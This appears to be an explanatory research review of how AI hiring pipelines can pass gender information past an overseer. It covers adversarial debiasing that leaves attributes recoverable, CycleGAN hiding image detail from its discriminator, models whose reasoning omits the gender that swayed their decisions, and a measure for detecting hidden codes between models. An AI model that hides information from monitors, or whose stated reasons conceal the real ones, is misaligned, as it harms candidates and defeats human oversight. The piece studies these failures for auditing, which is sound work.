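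None of these scorers had learned from biased labels, which would reward them for using patterns already present in the summariser's text. The classifier for Gemini's résumés was right 87.7% of the time, above the five-in-six threshold in the worked example with v = 0.6. If a scorer could match that accuracy for both men and women, its agreement with the recruiter would rise from 85% to about 86.3%. The 82.5% accuracy for GPT-4o-mini's résumés is just below the threshold, but under squared error, guesses that accurate would still lower the error from 0.105 to 0.086.

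A four-line summary would probably contain fewer clues. But a summariser that is given the candidate's name may already vary its wording by gender, even when nothing else in the application differs. The scorer would then have those differences in wording to learn from at the start of training.

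## Two earlier systems in which a training penalty left the information in place

An overseer that learned to recognise gender might catch a clue like *Fachkraft*, which a fixed list of forbidden words would miss. But two older experiments, neither about hiring, give reasons to doubt that training against such an overseer would stop the summariser from producing such clues. In one, a network learned to represent tweets while a second network penalised it for revealing the author's race, gender or age. In the other, a network learned to turn aerial photographs into maps while a second network penalised maps that did not look real. Both penalties seemed to work during training, but some of the unwanted information remained.

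### Training against an adversary

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, wanted classifiers that ignore who wrote a text. They mentioned hiring as a motive but used tweets because they knew of no suitable public data on hiring. They deleted the emojis and user names from the tweets, then set two tasks. One was to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis, and the other was whether it had mentioned another user.

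The race labels came from a collection of 59.2 million tweets. A statistical method had estimated each author's race from location and wording. Elazar and Goldberg treated African-American English and Standard American English as proxies for Black and white authors. The gender and age labels covered 436 Twitter users and came mainly from their LinkedIn profiles. Each dataset had at least 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing, with equal numbers from both groups, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

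Adversarial training repeats four steps:

1. An encoder reads a tweet and turns it into a list of 300 numbers.
2. A task classifier predicts the sentiment from these numbers, and an adversary guesses the author's race from the same numbers.
3. The training program adjusts the classifier and the adversary so that each makes smaller errors.
4. It adjusts the encoder so that the classifier's errors shrink and the adversary's errors grow.

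The encoder therefore learns to minimise

task loss − λ × adversary's loss

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the numbers contained no information about race, the adversary could do no better than guess.

### What a new classifier recovered

In the experiment on sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50% and stayed there, and it was 49.0% after 50 passes through the training data. Elazar and Goldberg then stopped changing the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to guess race from the encoder's output. The attacker had the same design as the adversary and was trained on the same tweets, but it was right 56.0% of the time.

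| Task | Attribute | Network trained only to predict the attribute | Attacker, no adversary during training | Attacker, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's own accuracy ended near 50% in all four experiments. The penalty removed some information, especially about race, but it barely changed how well the attacker could recover gender.

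A leak this small would reduce a scorer's squared error very little. In the worked example with v = 0.6, knowing gender for certain reduces it by 0.045. A yes-or-no clue that is right 56% of the time reduces it by about 0.0006, and one that is right 63.1% of the time reduces it by about 0.003.

The gap in accuracy between an adversary and an attacker can be much larger. In *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018) tested an adversarially trained model that encodes a sentence and then rebuilds it, with the sentiment supplied separately. With the penalty weight λ set to 1, the adversary correctly identified the sentiment of 52.75% of the training sentences. A new classifier of the same design was correct on 86.1% of the test sentences, and multiplying the penalty weight by ten lowered this only to 85.2%. Sentiment is not a protected attribute, and it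 may be harder to separate from the rest of a sentence than an author's gender. The encoder also had to keep enough information to rebuild the sentence, so its training encouraged it to retain more detail than a simple classification task would.

### When race helps to predict the label

In the balanced tweets, race had no overall relationship to sentiment, so it gave the task classifier little or no help. Elazar and Goldberg also built a version closer to biased labels, in which one group wrote 80% of the positive tweets and the other group wrote 80% of the negative ones. Race alone then predicted sentiment correctly four times out of five. They trained and tested the attacker on balanced tweets so that it could not score well just by recognising sentiment.

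Without an adversary, the attacker's accuracy rose from 64.5% on the balanced version to 73.5% on the unbalanced one. With the standard adversary, it rose from 56.0% to 60.6%. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries and different penalty weights, but the attacker's accuracy was even higher, between 62.0% and 69.4%. At the heaviest weight, the encoder no longer learned the sentiment task. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy to 58.6%, but task accuracy also fell somewhat. With two adversaries, the attacker still reached 70.8%.

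The sentiment classifier was right 76.8% of the time with the standard adversary, compared with 67.4% on balanced tweets with no adversary, so it was probably still using race. Elazar and Goldberg changed only which tweets went into the data. Each tweet kept the sentiment of its own emojis, so no labels were falsified, whereas a prejudiced recruiter might falsify them. The incentive to use race is still similar, because race improves the prediction beyond what the rest of the tweet allows.

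*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same kind of failure in models that predict age and names two conditions that make it more likely: an adversary with limited capacity, and a correlation between the unwanted attribute and the prediction target. Biased hiring labels create such a correlation.

### Why the adversary missed it

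Elazar and Goldberg were surprised by the gap between adversary and attacker, and tested one possible explanation, that the encoder had learned to remove race only from the tweets it was trained on. They trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%. Accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 64.3% across the four experiments, so the information was still present even in the training tweets.

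Rare words explain part of the leak. The tweets that attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words, such as "Bestfrand", than the tweets on which attackers disagreed. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that these words appeared too rarely in training for the encoder to lose their association with one group. A learned overseer could miss an unusual hobby or society in a summary for the same reason.

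The adversary also had a harder task than the attacker, because the encoder kept changing while the adversary learned, whereas the attacker learned from a fixed encoder. The encoder's penalty depends only on the current adversary's errors, and the encoder can cause those errors by rearranging the information instead of deleting it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, an encoder free of the attribute is not an equilibrium of adversarial training, so even an encoder that reached this state might not stay there.

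### A replication that weakened the result

Elazar later joined a team that re-examined the results for gender and age. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) reran the experiments with the original code and set aside 10,000 tweets by people who did not appear in the training data. After adversarial training, the attackers still identified gender 53.7% of the time and age 53.5% of the time, both significantly better than chance.

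The same attackers mostly failed on other collections of text, with accuracy close to 50% on hotel reviews and social media posts. For gender, accuracy was 52.6% on tweets by 100 new authors. The clearest exception was age in blogs, at 55.1%. Attackers trained on an encoder that had been trained without an adversary did no better on new collections, with accuracies between 50% and 52%. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had learned correlations specific to one sample, which would not bias decisions about new texts.

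This considerably weakens the evidence on gender and age. In the screening task, a correlation found only in the company's archive could still earn reward during training, but it would probably make the scorer treat new candidates erratically rather than consistently favour men.

Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, which had leaked the most in the original study. Elazar and Goldberg's attacker had reached 59.7% on 166,000 tweets that were not used in the adversarial training but came from the same collection. Race is also an unusually easy case, because the labels were based partly on the words people used in their tweets. Barrett and colleagues describe their results as "orthogonal" to Elazar and Goldberg's main claim in 2018, that adversarial training does not always remove bias.

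Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) support that claim in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. They compared several removal methods, including an adversarial one, on tweets from the same race-labelled collection, using a version of BERT fine-tuned for each task. The best earlier method still left race predictable at 12 to 13 percentage points above chance. After they applied their own method, the best of several classifiers predicted race at close to chance. Their method reduced task accuracy more as the link between race and sentiment grew stronger, so removal may reduce accuracy most where labels are biased.

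Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, report a better trade-off between hiding gender and preserving profession in online biographies. When a classifier could predict gender from their representations little better than chance, it could still predict profession with about 74% accuracy, compared with 61% for the best version of Akbari and colleagues' method. Simai and colleagues also prove that complete removal is possible under ideal conditions, but acknowledge that training may not reach them. Both methods were built to remove information from lists of numbers, not from written summaries.

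### Photographs rebuilt from maps

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a method for translating one kind of image into another without matched pairs. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph into a map, and another, G, turns a map into a photograph. A discriminator, trained to tell real maps from generated ones, penalises F when a map looks generated. A second penalty measures how far a photograph x differs from the version that G rebuilds from its map:

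reconstruction loss = ‖G(F(x)) − x‖

The training also includes the reverse journey, from map to photograph and back.

These two penalties conflict because a map omits details needed to rebuild the photograph, such as the colour of a roof and the position of most trees. Suppose half the roofs in the photographs are dotted and half are plain, but a real map shows them all in the same grey. If F draws every roof in an identical grey, G will get some of them wrong, which increases the reconstruction loss. If F instead uses one grey for dotted roofs and another for plain ones, and the difference is too slight for the discriminator to detect, G can learn to rebuild the right roof. The reconstruction loss then falls and the maps still look real.

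The trained networks behaved this way. One photograph that was not in the training data showed a white roof with black dots. The roof looked solid grey on the generated map, yet G put the dots back precisely. Chu and colleagues saw similar results for nearly every photograph, and also when they trained on other kinds of images.

They gathered several pieces of evidence that the map itself contained the missing detail:

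- When they increased the contrast, apparently blank areas of the generated map showed fine variation that a real map lacked.
- When they added random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, which a person would not notice, the rebuilt photograph changed almost as much as it did with far stronger noise.
- Ordinary JPEG compression of the map also ruined the reconstruction.
- When they edited a tree into a photograph in one of two places, the generated map changed slightly. Adding both changes to the original map made G draw both trees.

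The noise test is especially convincing because a change too small to see should have made little difference if G had used the visible streets and buildings or filled in typical roofs.

G also adapted to F. As training went on, Chu and colleagues needed smaller and smaller changes to a map to make G produce a photograph of their choice. They describe this as cooperation between the networks, although the training objective included only realism and reconstruction.

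Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, looked for the same effect in CycleGAN and two related methods, UNIT and MUNIT. They replaced every colour in a generated map with the nearest colour that real maps use, then measured how much the reconstruction error rose. A large rise means that G depended on faint colour variations.

| Method | Rise in error, aerial photographs | Rise in error, video-game street scenes |
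|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 21.8 | 27.4 |
| UNIT | 19.6 | 6.4 |
| MUNIT with a reconstruction penalty | 21.4 | 2.5 |

Bashkirova and colleagues conclude that all three methods conceal information. The results on aerial photographs support this well, but those on street scenes are less clear for UNIT and MUNIT because they varied by more than the average rise. Two changes to the training reduced the effect in CycleGAN but did not eliminate it. Later work such as *StegoGAN* (2024) treats the original finding as established.

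Bashkirova and colleagues also explain why the discriminator misses the signal. It receives real and generated maps, but never a pair identified as showing the same place, so it can only test whether a faint variation is normal for maps in general. The overseer in the screening task has a similar limitation. It receives Keller's summary without her application, so it cannot detect what the summariser selected from it.

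### How closely the two systems match the screening task

| Screening task | Tweets | Photographs and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Application | A tweet | An aerial photograph |
| Summariser | The encoder | F, which draws the map |
| Scorer | The task classifier | G, which rebuilds the photograph |
| Overseer | The adversary, which guesses race, gender or age | The discriminator, which judges whether a map looks real |
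| Label | Sentiment, or whether the tweet mentioned a user | The original photograph |

The adversary in the tweet experiments is stricter than the overseer who reads Keller's summary, because it penalises the model when the protected attribute can be recovered, even if the attribute is never mentioned. Even so, the penalty could be low while a new classifier was still able to recover the attribute.

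The comparison with a written summary is looser here, because the encoder produces a list of 300 numbers. Only the 80/20 version clearly rewarded the encoder for keeping information about race, and even that version's labels were accurate.

The maps match the structure of the screening task more closely. F does better when G succeeds, both networks learn together, and the discriminator scores appearance, much as an overseer checks wording. All the conditions for the incentive hold except the biased label. Nothing in the experiment corresponds to a recruiter's prejudice, because the photograph accurately records what G should produce, and the dots on the roof are unwanted only because maps don't normally show them. The experiment does show that two networks can learn to pass on information despite a penalty.

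This is also much easier with images than with text. A map has thousands of pixels, and the training program can calculate how a tiny change in each one would affect the rebuilt photograph. A summariser can only swap one word for another, so its training relies more on trial and error. Subramanian and colleagues note that adversarial training and reconstruction penalties are both hard to apply to text because sentences are discrete, and that the usual workarounds are slow and unstable.

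A summariser, however, has far less to convey. G needs many details to rebuild a photograph, while a scorer that has learned from a biased recruiter gains from a single yes-or-no fact about each candidate. In the German résumés, a handful of ordinary words usually conveyed that fact before any training had rewarded the summariser for conveying it.

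## Hiring decisions moved by gender that the model does not cite

An employer who distrusts the summaries could ask the scorer to explain its ratings. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer could check it for any mention of gender, but this check can miss gender's influence. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for attributes that change a model's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons. They found that gender did this in hiring decisions for five of seven models.

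### A changed decision and a missing reason

The search runs swap tests on résumés, for gender and many other attributes. The model decides whether to interview the candidate in each version and gives its reasoning. If the two decisions differ, the pair is a flip. Arcuschin and colleagues call an attribute an "unverbalized bias" if it meets two conditions:

- Influence: significantly more flips go in one direction than in the other.
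- No citation: the model gives the attribute as a reason in at most 30% of the flips.

Dismissing gender as "not a factor" counts as citing it, but merely repeating the candidate's pronouns does not. "Bias" here means any systematic shift in decisions, fair or unfair.

The influence condition uses McNemar's test, which ignores all the pairs where the decision stayed the same. Suppose that among 1,000 pairs, 70 flips favour the woman and 30 favour the man. The model then accepts women 4 percentage points more often, and the test statistic is

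(70 − 30)² / (70 + 30) = 16

If gender made no difference, a value this high would occur about 6 times in 100,000. The models' output is partly random, so a decision can flip even when the résumé stays the same. Random flips should favour men and women equally often, which is why the test measures the direction of the flips.

Random flips also make the citation condition easier to meet than it seems. If the 30 flips in favour of men are random, about 30 of the 70 in favour of women probably are too, which leaves 40 that gender caused. A model that cited gender in 30 of those 40 would have a citation rate of 30% across all 100 flips, so it would still count as not citing gender. Arcuschin and colleagues illustrate one gender effect in detail, from a university admissions task, and its citation rate was 10.9%. Even at that low rate, the model could have cited gender in a fair share of the flips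 that gender caused.

### How the search works

The hiring task has 1,336 inputs, each a résumé with a job description. They come from a dataset that Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had used to look for race and gender bias. Karvonen and Marks chose those attributes themselves, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues automated the choice:

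1. A program sorts the inputs into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 and proposes attributes that might sway a biased reader. It does not see the tested model's decisions.
2. A second model writes two versions of each résumé. For gender, it might change "Allison Kelly (She/her)" to "Allen Kelly (He/him)" and leave everything else alone.
3. A third model checks a sample of the pairs for unrelated changes, and the search drops the attribute if fewer than 75% of them pass.
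4. The tested model evaluates some of the original résumés. If it already cites the attribute in more than 30% of its answers, the search drops the attribute.
5. The tested model evaluates the pairs in growing batches. After each batch, the program checks both the citations and the flips.

The third step removed 167 of the 257 attributes proposed for hiring. It removed résumé length, for example, because the shorter versions also left out some of the candidate's achievements. A preference for the longer versions could have been a sensible preference for candidates who had achieved more.

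With 90 attributes left and the usual significance threshold of 0.05, four or five would pass by chance even if none had any effect. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the threshold by the number of attributes tested. With 80 attributes, the threshold is 0.000625. The split of 70 to 30 would pass, but a split of 60 to 30 would not, because the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance alone is about 0.0016.

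Checking repeatedly makes a false positive more likely, so the significance threshold starts out much stricter and relaxes as more inputs are tested. Halfway through the inputs, an attribute needs a p-value of roughly one in a million to pass early. The search also drops an attribute once its estimated chance of reaching significance falls below 1%. These two rules save about a third of the computation.

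Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because the strict tests suppress borderline findings. This is a good reason to think they missed some effects, but the effect sizes they reported may be too high, because an effect that is overestimated by chance is more likely to pass a strict test.

### Eleven effects in favour of women

The seven models, all from 2025, screened candidates for an IT job at Meta. The search produced six ways of varying gender. Some changed pronouns, some changed first names, and others added a word, as in "male Director". Each number in the table is the result for one of these six ways.

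| Model | Uncited advantage for women, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8, 2.8, 3.2, 5.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1, 3.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | none |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | none |

All eleven effects favour women, whereas the recruiter in the worked example rejected qualified women. These findings don't contradict the example, because nobody had trained these models on a recruiter's decisions. As with the admissions scores, training on labels that favoured men would have to cancel this preference before it could make the models favour men.

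Six ways of varying gender and seven models make 42 combinations. In 11 of the other 31, the search excluded gender because the model cited it too often. Arcuschin and colleagues describe these exclusions as significant effects, but according to an appendix, the same label also covers attributes the search dropped before testing any pairs. There could therefore be fewer than 11 openly cited gender effects.

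A model with no uncited effects may still be biased. Grok 4.1 Fast mentions candidates' backgrounds much more often than the other models. In the admissions task, it cited race in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. The search dropped race for Grok before testing it on pairs, so the comparison shows only that Grok cites race more often. It doesn't establish Arcuschin and colleagues' claim that the same bias operates in both models.

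The method for calculating the gender effects' confidence intervals treats the two versions as unrelated groups of candidates. It ignores the pairing that McNemar's test uses, so the intervals are too wide and some results look less certain than they are. For example, GPT-4.1's effect of 3.0 points has a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 6.2, which includes zero.

The wording of the edits is a more serious source of uncertainty. When the researchers generated new pairs three times for Gemma 3 12B, one measure of the advantage for women was positive each time but varied in size, at 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points. Some edits may also have signalled more than gender, such as changing "Neil" to the much rarer "Neila".

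### Sixty-three flips without a mention of race or gender

Karvonen and Marks, working by hand, had found a larger bias in the same direction. They changed the names and pronouns on 111 real IT résumés and asked language models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

With a short prompt, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Meta's description included statements about diversity, but the bias remained about the same without them.

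The measured bias disappeared when three commercial models were asked to reason briefly before deciding, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Arcuschin and colleagues found smaller effects, which they consider consistent with these results because reasoning can reduce the bias.

Karvonen and Marks then searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. In the settings with significant bias, they found no mention of race or gender as a justification. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4 with its longer, trained form of reasoning, in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. The decision flipped for 63 résumés when the demographic signals changed, and the reasoning never acknowledged those signals. Some of the flips may have been random, but the problem with the 30% limit doesn't arise here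 because the number of acknowledgments was zero.

In one printed pair of résumés, Tamika Williams and Todd Baker have the same career in military IT. The model praised the experience of both and criticised the format of both. It called Williams's skills transferable and accepted her, but rejected Baker partly for his lack of experience at modern technology companies. The pair illustrates the pattern but doesn't prove what caused the different decisions, because race and gender change together and a single difference could be random.

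Better evidence about the cause comes from changing the models internally. As a language model reads, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged these for texts about men and for texts about women, and used the difference to define a direction, u, in each layer. They then edited every activation v as the model read a résumé:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

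⟨v, u⟩ measures how far the activation points in the gender direction, and b is the midpoint between the two averages. The edit therefore moves every candidate's activation to the midpoint along that direction. The researchers did the same for race.

In the four open models tested, the edits reduced the bias to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below 1 point. This is good evidence that the models used internal information about race and gender. The race edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college, even though the direction it used was derived from other texts.

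In the realistic setting, the intervention raised Gemma 3 12B's overall acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to bias correction, but this increase seems large for bias correction alone, so the edits may also have affected how the model judged candidates in general.

### How later training changes the preference

Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, so that models trained not to disadvantage certain groups now favour them. They did not test this, but said that comparing models before and after such training would help. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) made a similar comparison in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. They tested 20 finished models and 9 that had only learned to predict text, and could match 10 of the finished models to an earlier version.

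They generated artificial résumés for 177 US occupations, each with an explicit statement of the candidate's gender, race and disability status. Each model chose between two candidates with different qualifications in 70,800 pairs. A regression then separated the influences on its choices:

log-odds of choosing a candidate = demographic weights × demographic differences + qualification weights × qualification differences + an effect of order

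| Group | Weight in finished models | Chosen over an otherwise identical rival | Growth in weight during later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | +0.119 | 53.0% | 396% |
| Black candidates, compared with white | +0.079 | 52.0% | 413% |
| Disabled candidates, compared with non-disabled | −0.066 | 48.4% | 152% |

The advantage for women is about as large as that of an extra year of education. Human employers in earlier swap tests also favoured women, by 4%, but gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41% fewer. Training a model on an employer's own records could therefore give it very different biases from the ones it already has.

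The growth figures are less dramatic than they sound, because every weight in this kind of regression rises when choices become less random. The earlier versions had chosen almost at random, so the weights on qualifications also grew, by 235% to 352%. Relative to qualifications, the weight on being a woman grew by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.5, and the penalty for disability shrank. Applicants would still notice the growth, since gender had little effect on the earlier models' choices.

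These results partly support the idea of overcorrection. All 20 finished models favoured women, so the preference is not limited to IT jobs. But Wang and colleagues could not isolate the effect of safety training, because they compared models before and after all of their later training, which also teaches models to follow instructions.

The disability penalty does not fit a simple rule of favouring every disadvantaged group. Wang and colleagues offer an explanation based on the safety data for Olmo 3, a family of models with public training data. Conversations supporting equality for disabled people were 34% rarer than those supporting gender equality and 40% rarer than those supporting racial equality. But nobody retrained a model on more balanced data to test this.

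The models in this study answered only "1" or "2", so the study does not test whether they would have cited gender.

Which gender a model favors can also depend on the question. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*. Overall, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most of them recommended lower pay for her. Asking the models for reasons did not reliably reduce the bias, but it made them less likely to hire anyone.

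### What an overseer could learn from the reasoning

Suppose the scorer explains why it gave Keller 70 points and doesn't mention gender. An unbiased scorer would write such an explanation, but Claude Sonnet 4 also left gender out of its explanations in all 63 flips. The overseer therefore can't tell from the explanation whether gender affected the score, and would need to run a swap test on the application.

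These experiments are only partly comparable to the screening task, because most of these models read the candidate's name and pronouns, while the scorer sees only a summary without them. The experiments therefore show that a model can use gender without citing it, but they don't show that a scorer could infer gender from four neutral lines. The alumni network is closer to what the scorer sees, but it is still a much clearer clue to gender than most summaries would contain.

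The summariser's position is more similar because it reads the whole file. It could treat facts as selectively as the reasoning about Williams and Baker did, for example by calling Brandt's insurance experience "transferable" and Keller's "limited to insurance".

Even a stricter check of the reasoning would miss some cases. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their check does not catch a model that cites a proxy for gender instead of gender itself. For example, a scorer could cite Keller's career break.

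### Omission without concealment

None of this shows that the models were hiding their reasons. Arcuschin and colleagues treat the written reasoning as an output people can monitor, not as a reliable record of how the model reached its decision. They argue that the omissions, deliberate or not, weaken this monitoring.

The model's failure to cite gender could have innocent explanations. A preference that changes three decisions in a hundred may tip close cases without appearing in the written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks also suggest that reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems, where a model needs the steps to find the answer. In résumé screening, a model can easily produce a plausible justification for either decision.

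The search cannot distinguish a model that leaves a bias out of its reasoning from one that hides it. To test the search, Arcuschin and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to favour certain loan applicants and keep this out of its reasoning. The search found 34 of 40 such biases and gave them the same label as the preferences it found in models that had received no such instruction.

Looking inside the models has not settled the question either. Karvonen and Marks found hints that some later layers represented demographic information missing from the written reasoning. But they examined only a few models, worried that they might have picked out convenient patterns, and got inconsistent results when they tried to extend the method.

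The main experiments also did not penalise the models for mentioning gender in their reasoning, and the models still left it out. So if a summariser trained under an overseer's penalty leaves gender out, the penalty may not be the reason.

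## Telling a hidden code from an ordinary correlation

Suppose a trained summariser never mentions gender, yet the scorer's ratings follow the recruiter's preference for men. The summaries might contain a clue anyone could spot, such as the name of a women's college. Or the two models might have developed a shared pattern of wording that means nothing to anyone else. That would be a hidden code, also called steganography, in which an ordinary-looking text carries information that one reader can use and a comparable reader cannot. Either one harms candidates, but a careful auditor can find an open clue in the summaries and may never notice a hidden code.

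Anwar and colleagues propose a way to tell a hidden code from an ordinary correlation. An auditor gives the same text to two readers, only one of which could know the code, and compares how much the text improves each reader's decisions.

### Information that a reader can use

In standard information theory, the amount of information in a message doesn't depend on who reads it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages about an opponent's plans. Their mutual information with the plans is high, even for someone who has no hope of decrypting them. The paper's alternative, usable information, counts only what a particular class of readers, V, can learn from a text X about an outcome Y:

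I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss that any reader in the class can achieve when predicting Y without the text, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest with the text. If the class includes every possible reader, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also describes a version for single cases, which Keller's file can illustrate. A scorer that uses only the fact that she is qualified assigns a probability of 0.3 to the recruiter's actual decision, a rejection. A scorer that can also detect her gender assigns it 0.6, so the clue to gender is worth log₂(0.6/0.3) = 1 bit. For a qualified woman whom the recruiter accepted, the same clue is worth log₂(0.4/0.7) ≈ −0.81 bits, because it makes the prediction worse. These values average 0.198 bits over all 400 applicants in the worked example, which is the incentive under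 log loss. Every value is zero for a scorer that can't detect the clue.

Processing a text can never increase its mutual information with an outcome, but it can increase the usable information, as decrypting a message does. This qualifies the earlier point that a summary can't reveal more about gender than the application does. A summariser could combine a hundred faint clues that the scorer would have missed and express the result in a single word choice. The scorer would then infer more about gender from the four-line summary than it could from the whole application.

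*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that how much information a model can use from a text also depends on the model's capacity and built-in tendencies. A text can contain a lot of information about gender in a form that a given model can barely use.

Anwar and colleagues replace log loss with any score the auditor cares about, such as accuracy, partly because comparing probabilities from different language models is unreliable. They also assume that a reader can ignore a text that doesn't help, so they count the gain as zero when a reader does worse with the text than without it.

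### The gap between two readers

The receiver is the reader that may know the code, which in the screening task is the scorer. The sentinel is a trusted reader of comparable ability that does not know the code. If I_rec and I_sen are the gains that the text brings to each, the steganographic gap is

gap = I_rec − I_sen

The normalised gap divides this by the receiver's gain:

normalised gap = (I_rec − I_sen) / I_rec = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

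A normalised gap of 0 means that the sentinel gains as much as the receiver, and 1 means that it gains nothing.

In the worked example with v = 0.6, a reader given only the candidates' qualifications agrees with the biased labels 85% of the time. Suppose an auditor gives the scorer and a sentinel these qualifications, then adds the summaries. The scorer's agreement rises by 5 points to 90%, and the sentinel's by 1 point to 86%. The gap between these gains is 4 points, or 0.8 when normalised by the scorer's gain.

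These figures could come from two clues in the same summaries. Suppose the summaries of 20 of the 100 qualified women name a women's college they attended. The recruiter rejected 12 of these women and accepted 8. A reader that recognises the college and rejects all 20 matches four more of the recruiter's decisions than one that accepts them all, which raises its agreement across the 400 applicants by 1 percentage point. The summariser also tends to use one of two near-synonyms for women and the other for men. Only the scorer has learned to use this difference, after training on thousands of these summaries.

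| Clues to gender in the summaries | Scorer | Sentinel | Gap in points | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The women's college only | 86% | 86% | 0 | 0 |
| The word preference only | 90% | 85% | 5 | 1 |
| Both | 90% | 86% | 4 | 0.8 |

Both readers can infer gender from the college, so it creates no gap between them. The scorer still rejects all 20 qualified women because of the college.

A gap of 4 points is hard to establish with only 400 applicants. The scorer and the sentinel differ on 80 women, of whom the recruiter rejected 48 and accepted 32. By McNemar's test, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7 times in 100. With 4,000 applicants and the same proportions, it would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

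The auditor's choice of score matters too. At v = 0.4, where knowing gender improves ratings but not accuracy, the gap in accuracy would be zero even if only the scorer could read gender. The scorer's squared error, however, would fall by 0.02, while the sentinel's would stay the same. If the scorer gives ratings, the auditor should therefore compare those as well as the accept-or-reject decisions they imply.

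### How the sentinel changes the answer

The summaries with both clues could produce a gap of 5 points, 4 points or zero, depending on the sentinel. A sentinel with no knowledge of the college would stay at 85%, leaving a gap of 5 points. One given thousands of the same summaries to learn from, along with the recruiter's decisions, could learn the preference in word choice, reach 90% and close the gap.

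A sentinel can also fail for a reason unrelated to reading. Suppose it can identify the women's college but has no information that this recruiter tends to reject women. It would accept the 20 women and stay at 85%, making the college look like part of a hidden code. The sentinel therefore needs as much information about the recruiter's habits as the scorer has.

Anwar and colleagues use a fair coin to illustrate the general problem. The text is a number, 1 for heads or 0 for tails, with random noise added. A receiver that answers "heads" whenever the number exceeds one half is right about 69% of the time, while a sentinel that can only answer "heads" is right 50% of the time. The gap is 19 points even though nobody has hidden anything. They argue, reasonably, that such a result correctly identifies an unsuitable sentinel, but an auditor with only one sentinel can't tell whether the gap comes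 from an unsuitable sentinel or a hidden code. They recommend comparing several sentinels of different ability, since a gap that persists with capable ones is stronger evidence of a code.

Even a well-matched sentinel can't show where a code came from. In the German résumés, the choice between near-synonyms revealed gender, though nobody had rewarded that choice. A scorer trained on such text might learn to use this cue while an outside reader missed it, which would create a positive gap even if the summariser had learned nothing.

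Another option is to always use people as the sentinel, or models that approximate what people understand. Anwar and colleagues suggest this for cases where oversight is meant to keep text intelligible to humans. That seems the most useful standard for an employer whose staff review the summaries.

### Experiments on reasoning traces

None of Anwar and colleagues' experiments involves hiring. Most concern reasoning traces, the working a language model writes before it answers. In these, the model is both summariser and scorer, because it writes the trace and then uses it.

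The simplest experiment used school maths problems. Qwen2.5-14B, the receiver, solved 32% of them without a trace and 91% with one. The sentinel was the same model, but the researchers disguised words in its copy of the trace. With nothing disguised, the gap between receiver and sentinel was close to zero. With half the words disguised, the sentinel solved 67%, a gap of 24 points. With everything disguised, it did worse than without a trace, so the normalised gap was 1. This shows that the measure responds to a known difference between readers, but the researchers created that difference themselves.

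With a weaker sentinel, the gap could be negative, because it compares gains rather than final scores and a model that starts lower has more room to improve. A smaller Qwen model solved 15% of the problems alone and 93% with the undisguised trace, a gain of 78 points compared with the receiver's 59.

In another experiment, three models learned to track a sequence of coin flips. Two of them learned to use private vocabularies of different sizes in their reasoning.

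| Receiver's private vocabulary | Sentinel's private vocabulary | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Large | None | 0.92 |
| Large | Small | 0.29 |
| Small | None | 0.70 |
| None | None | 0.01 |

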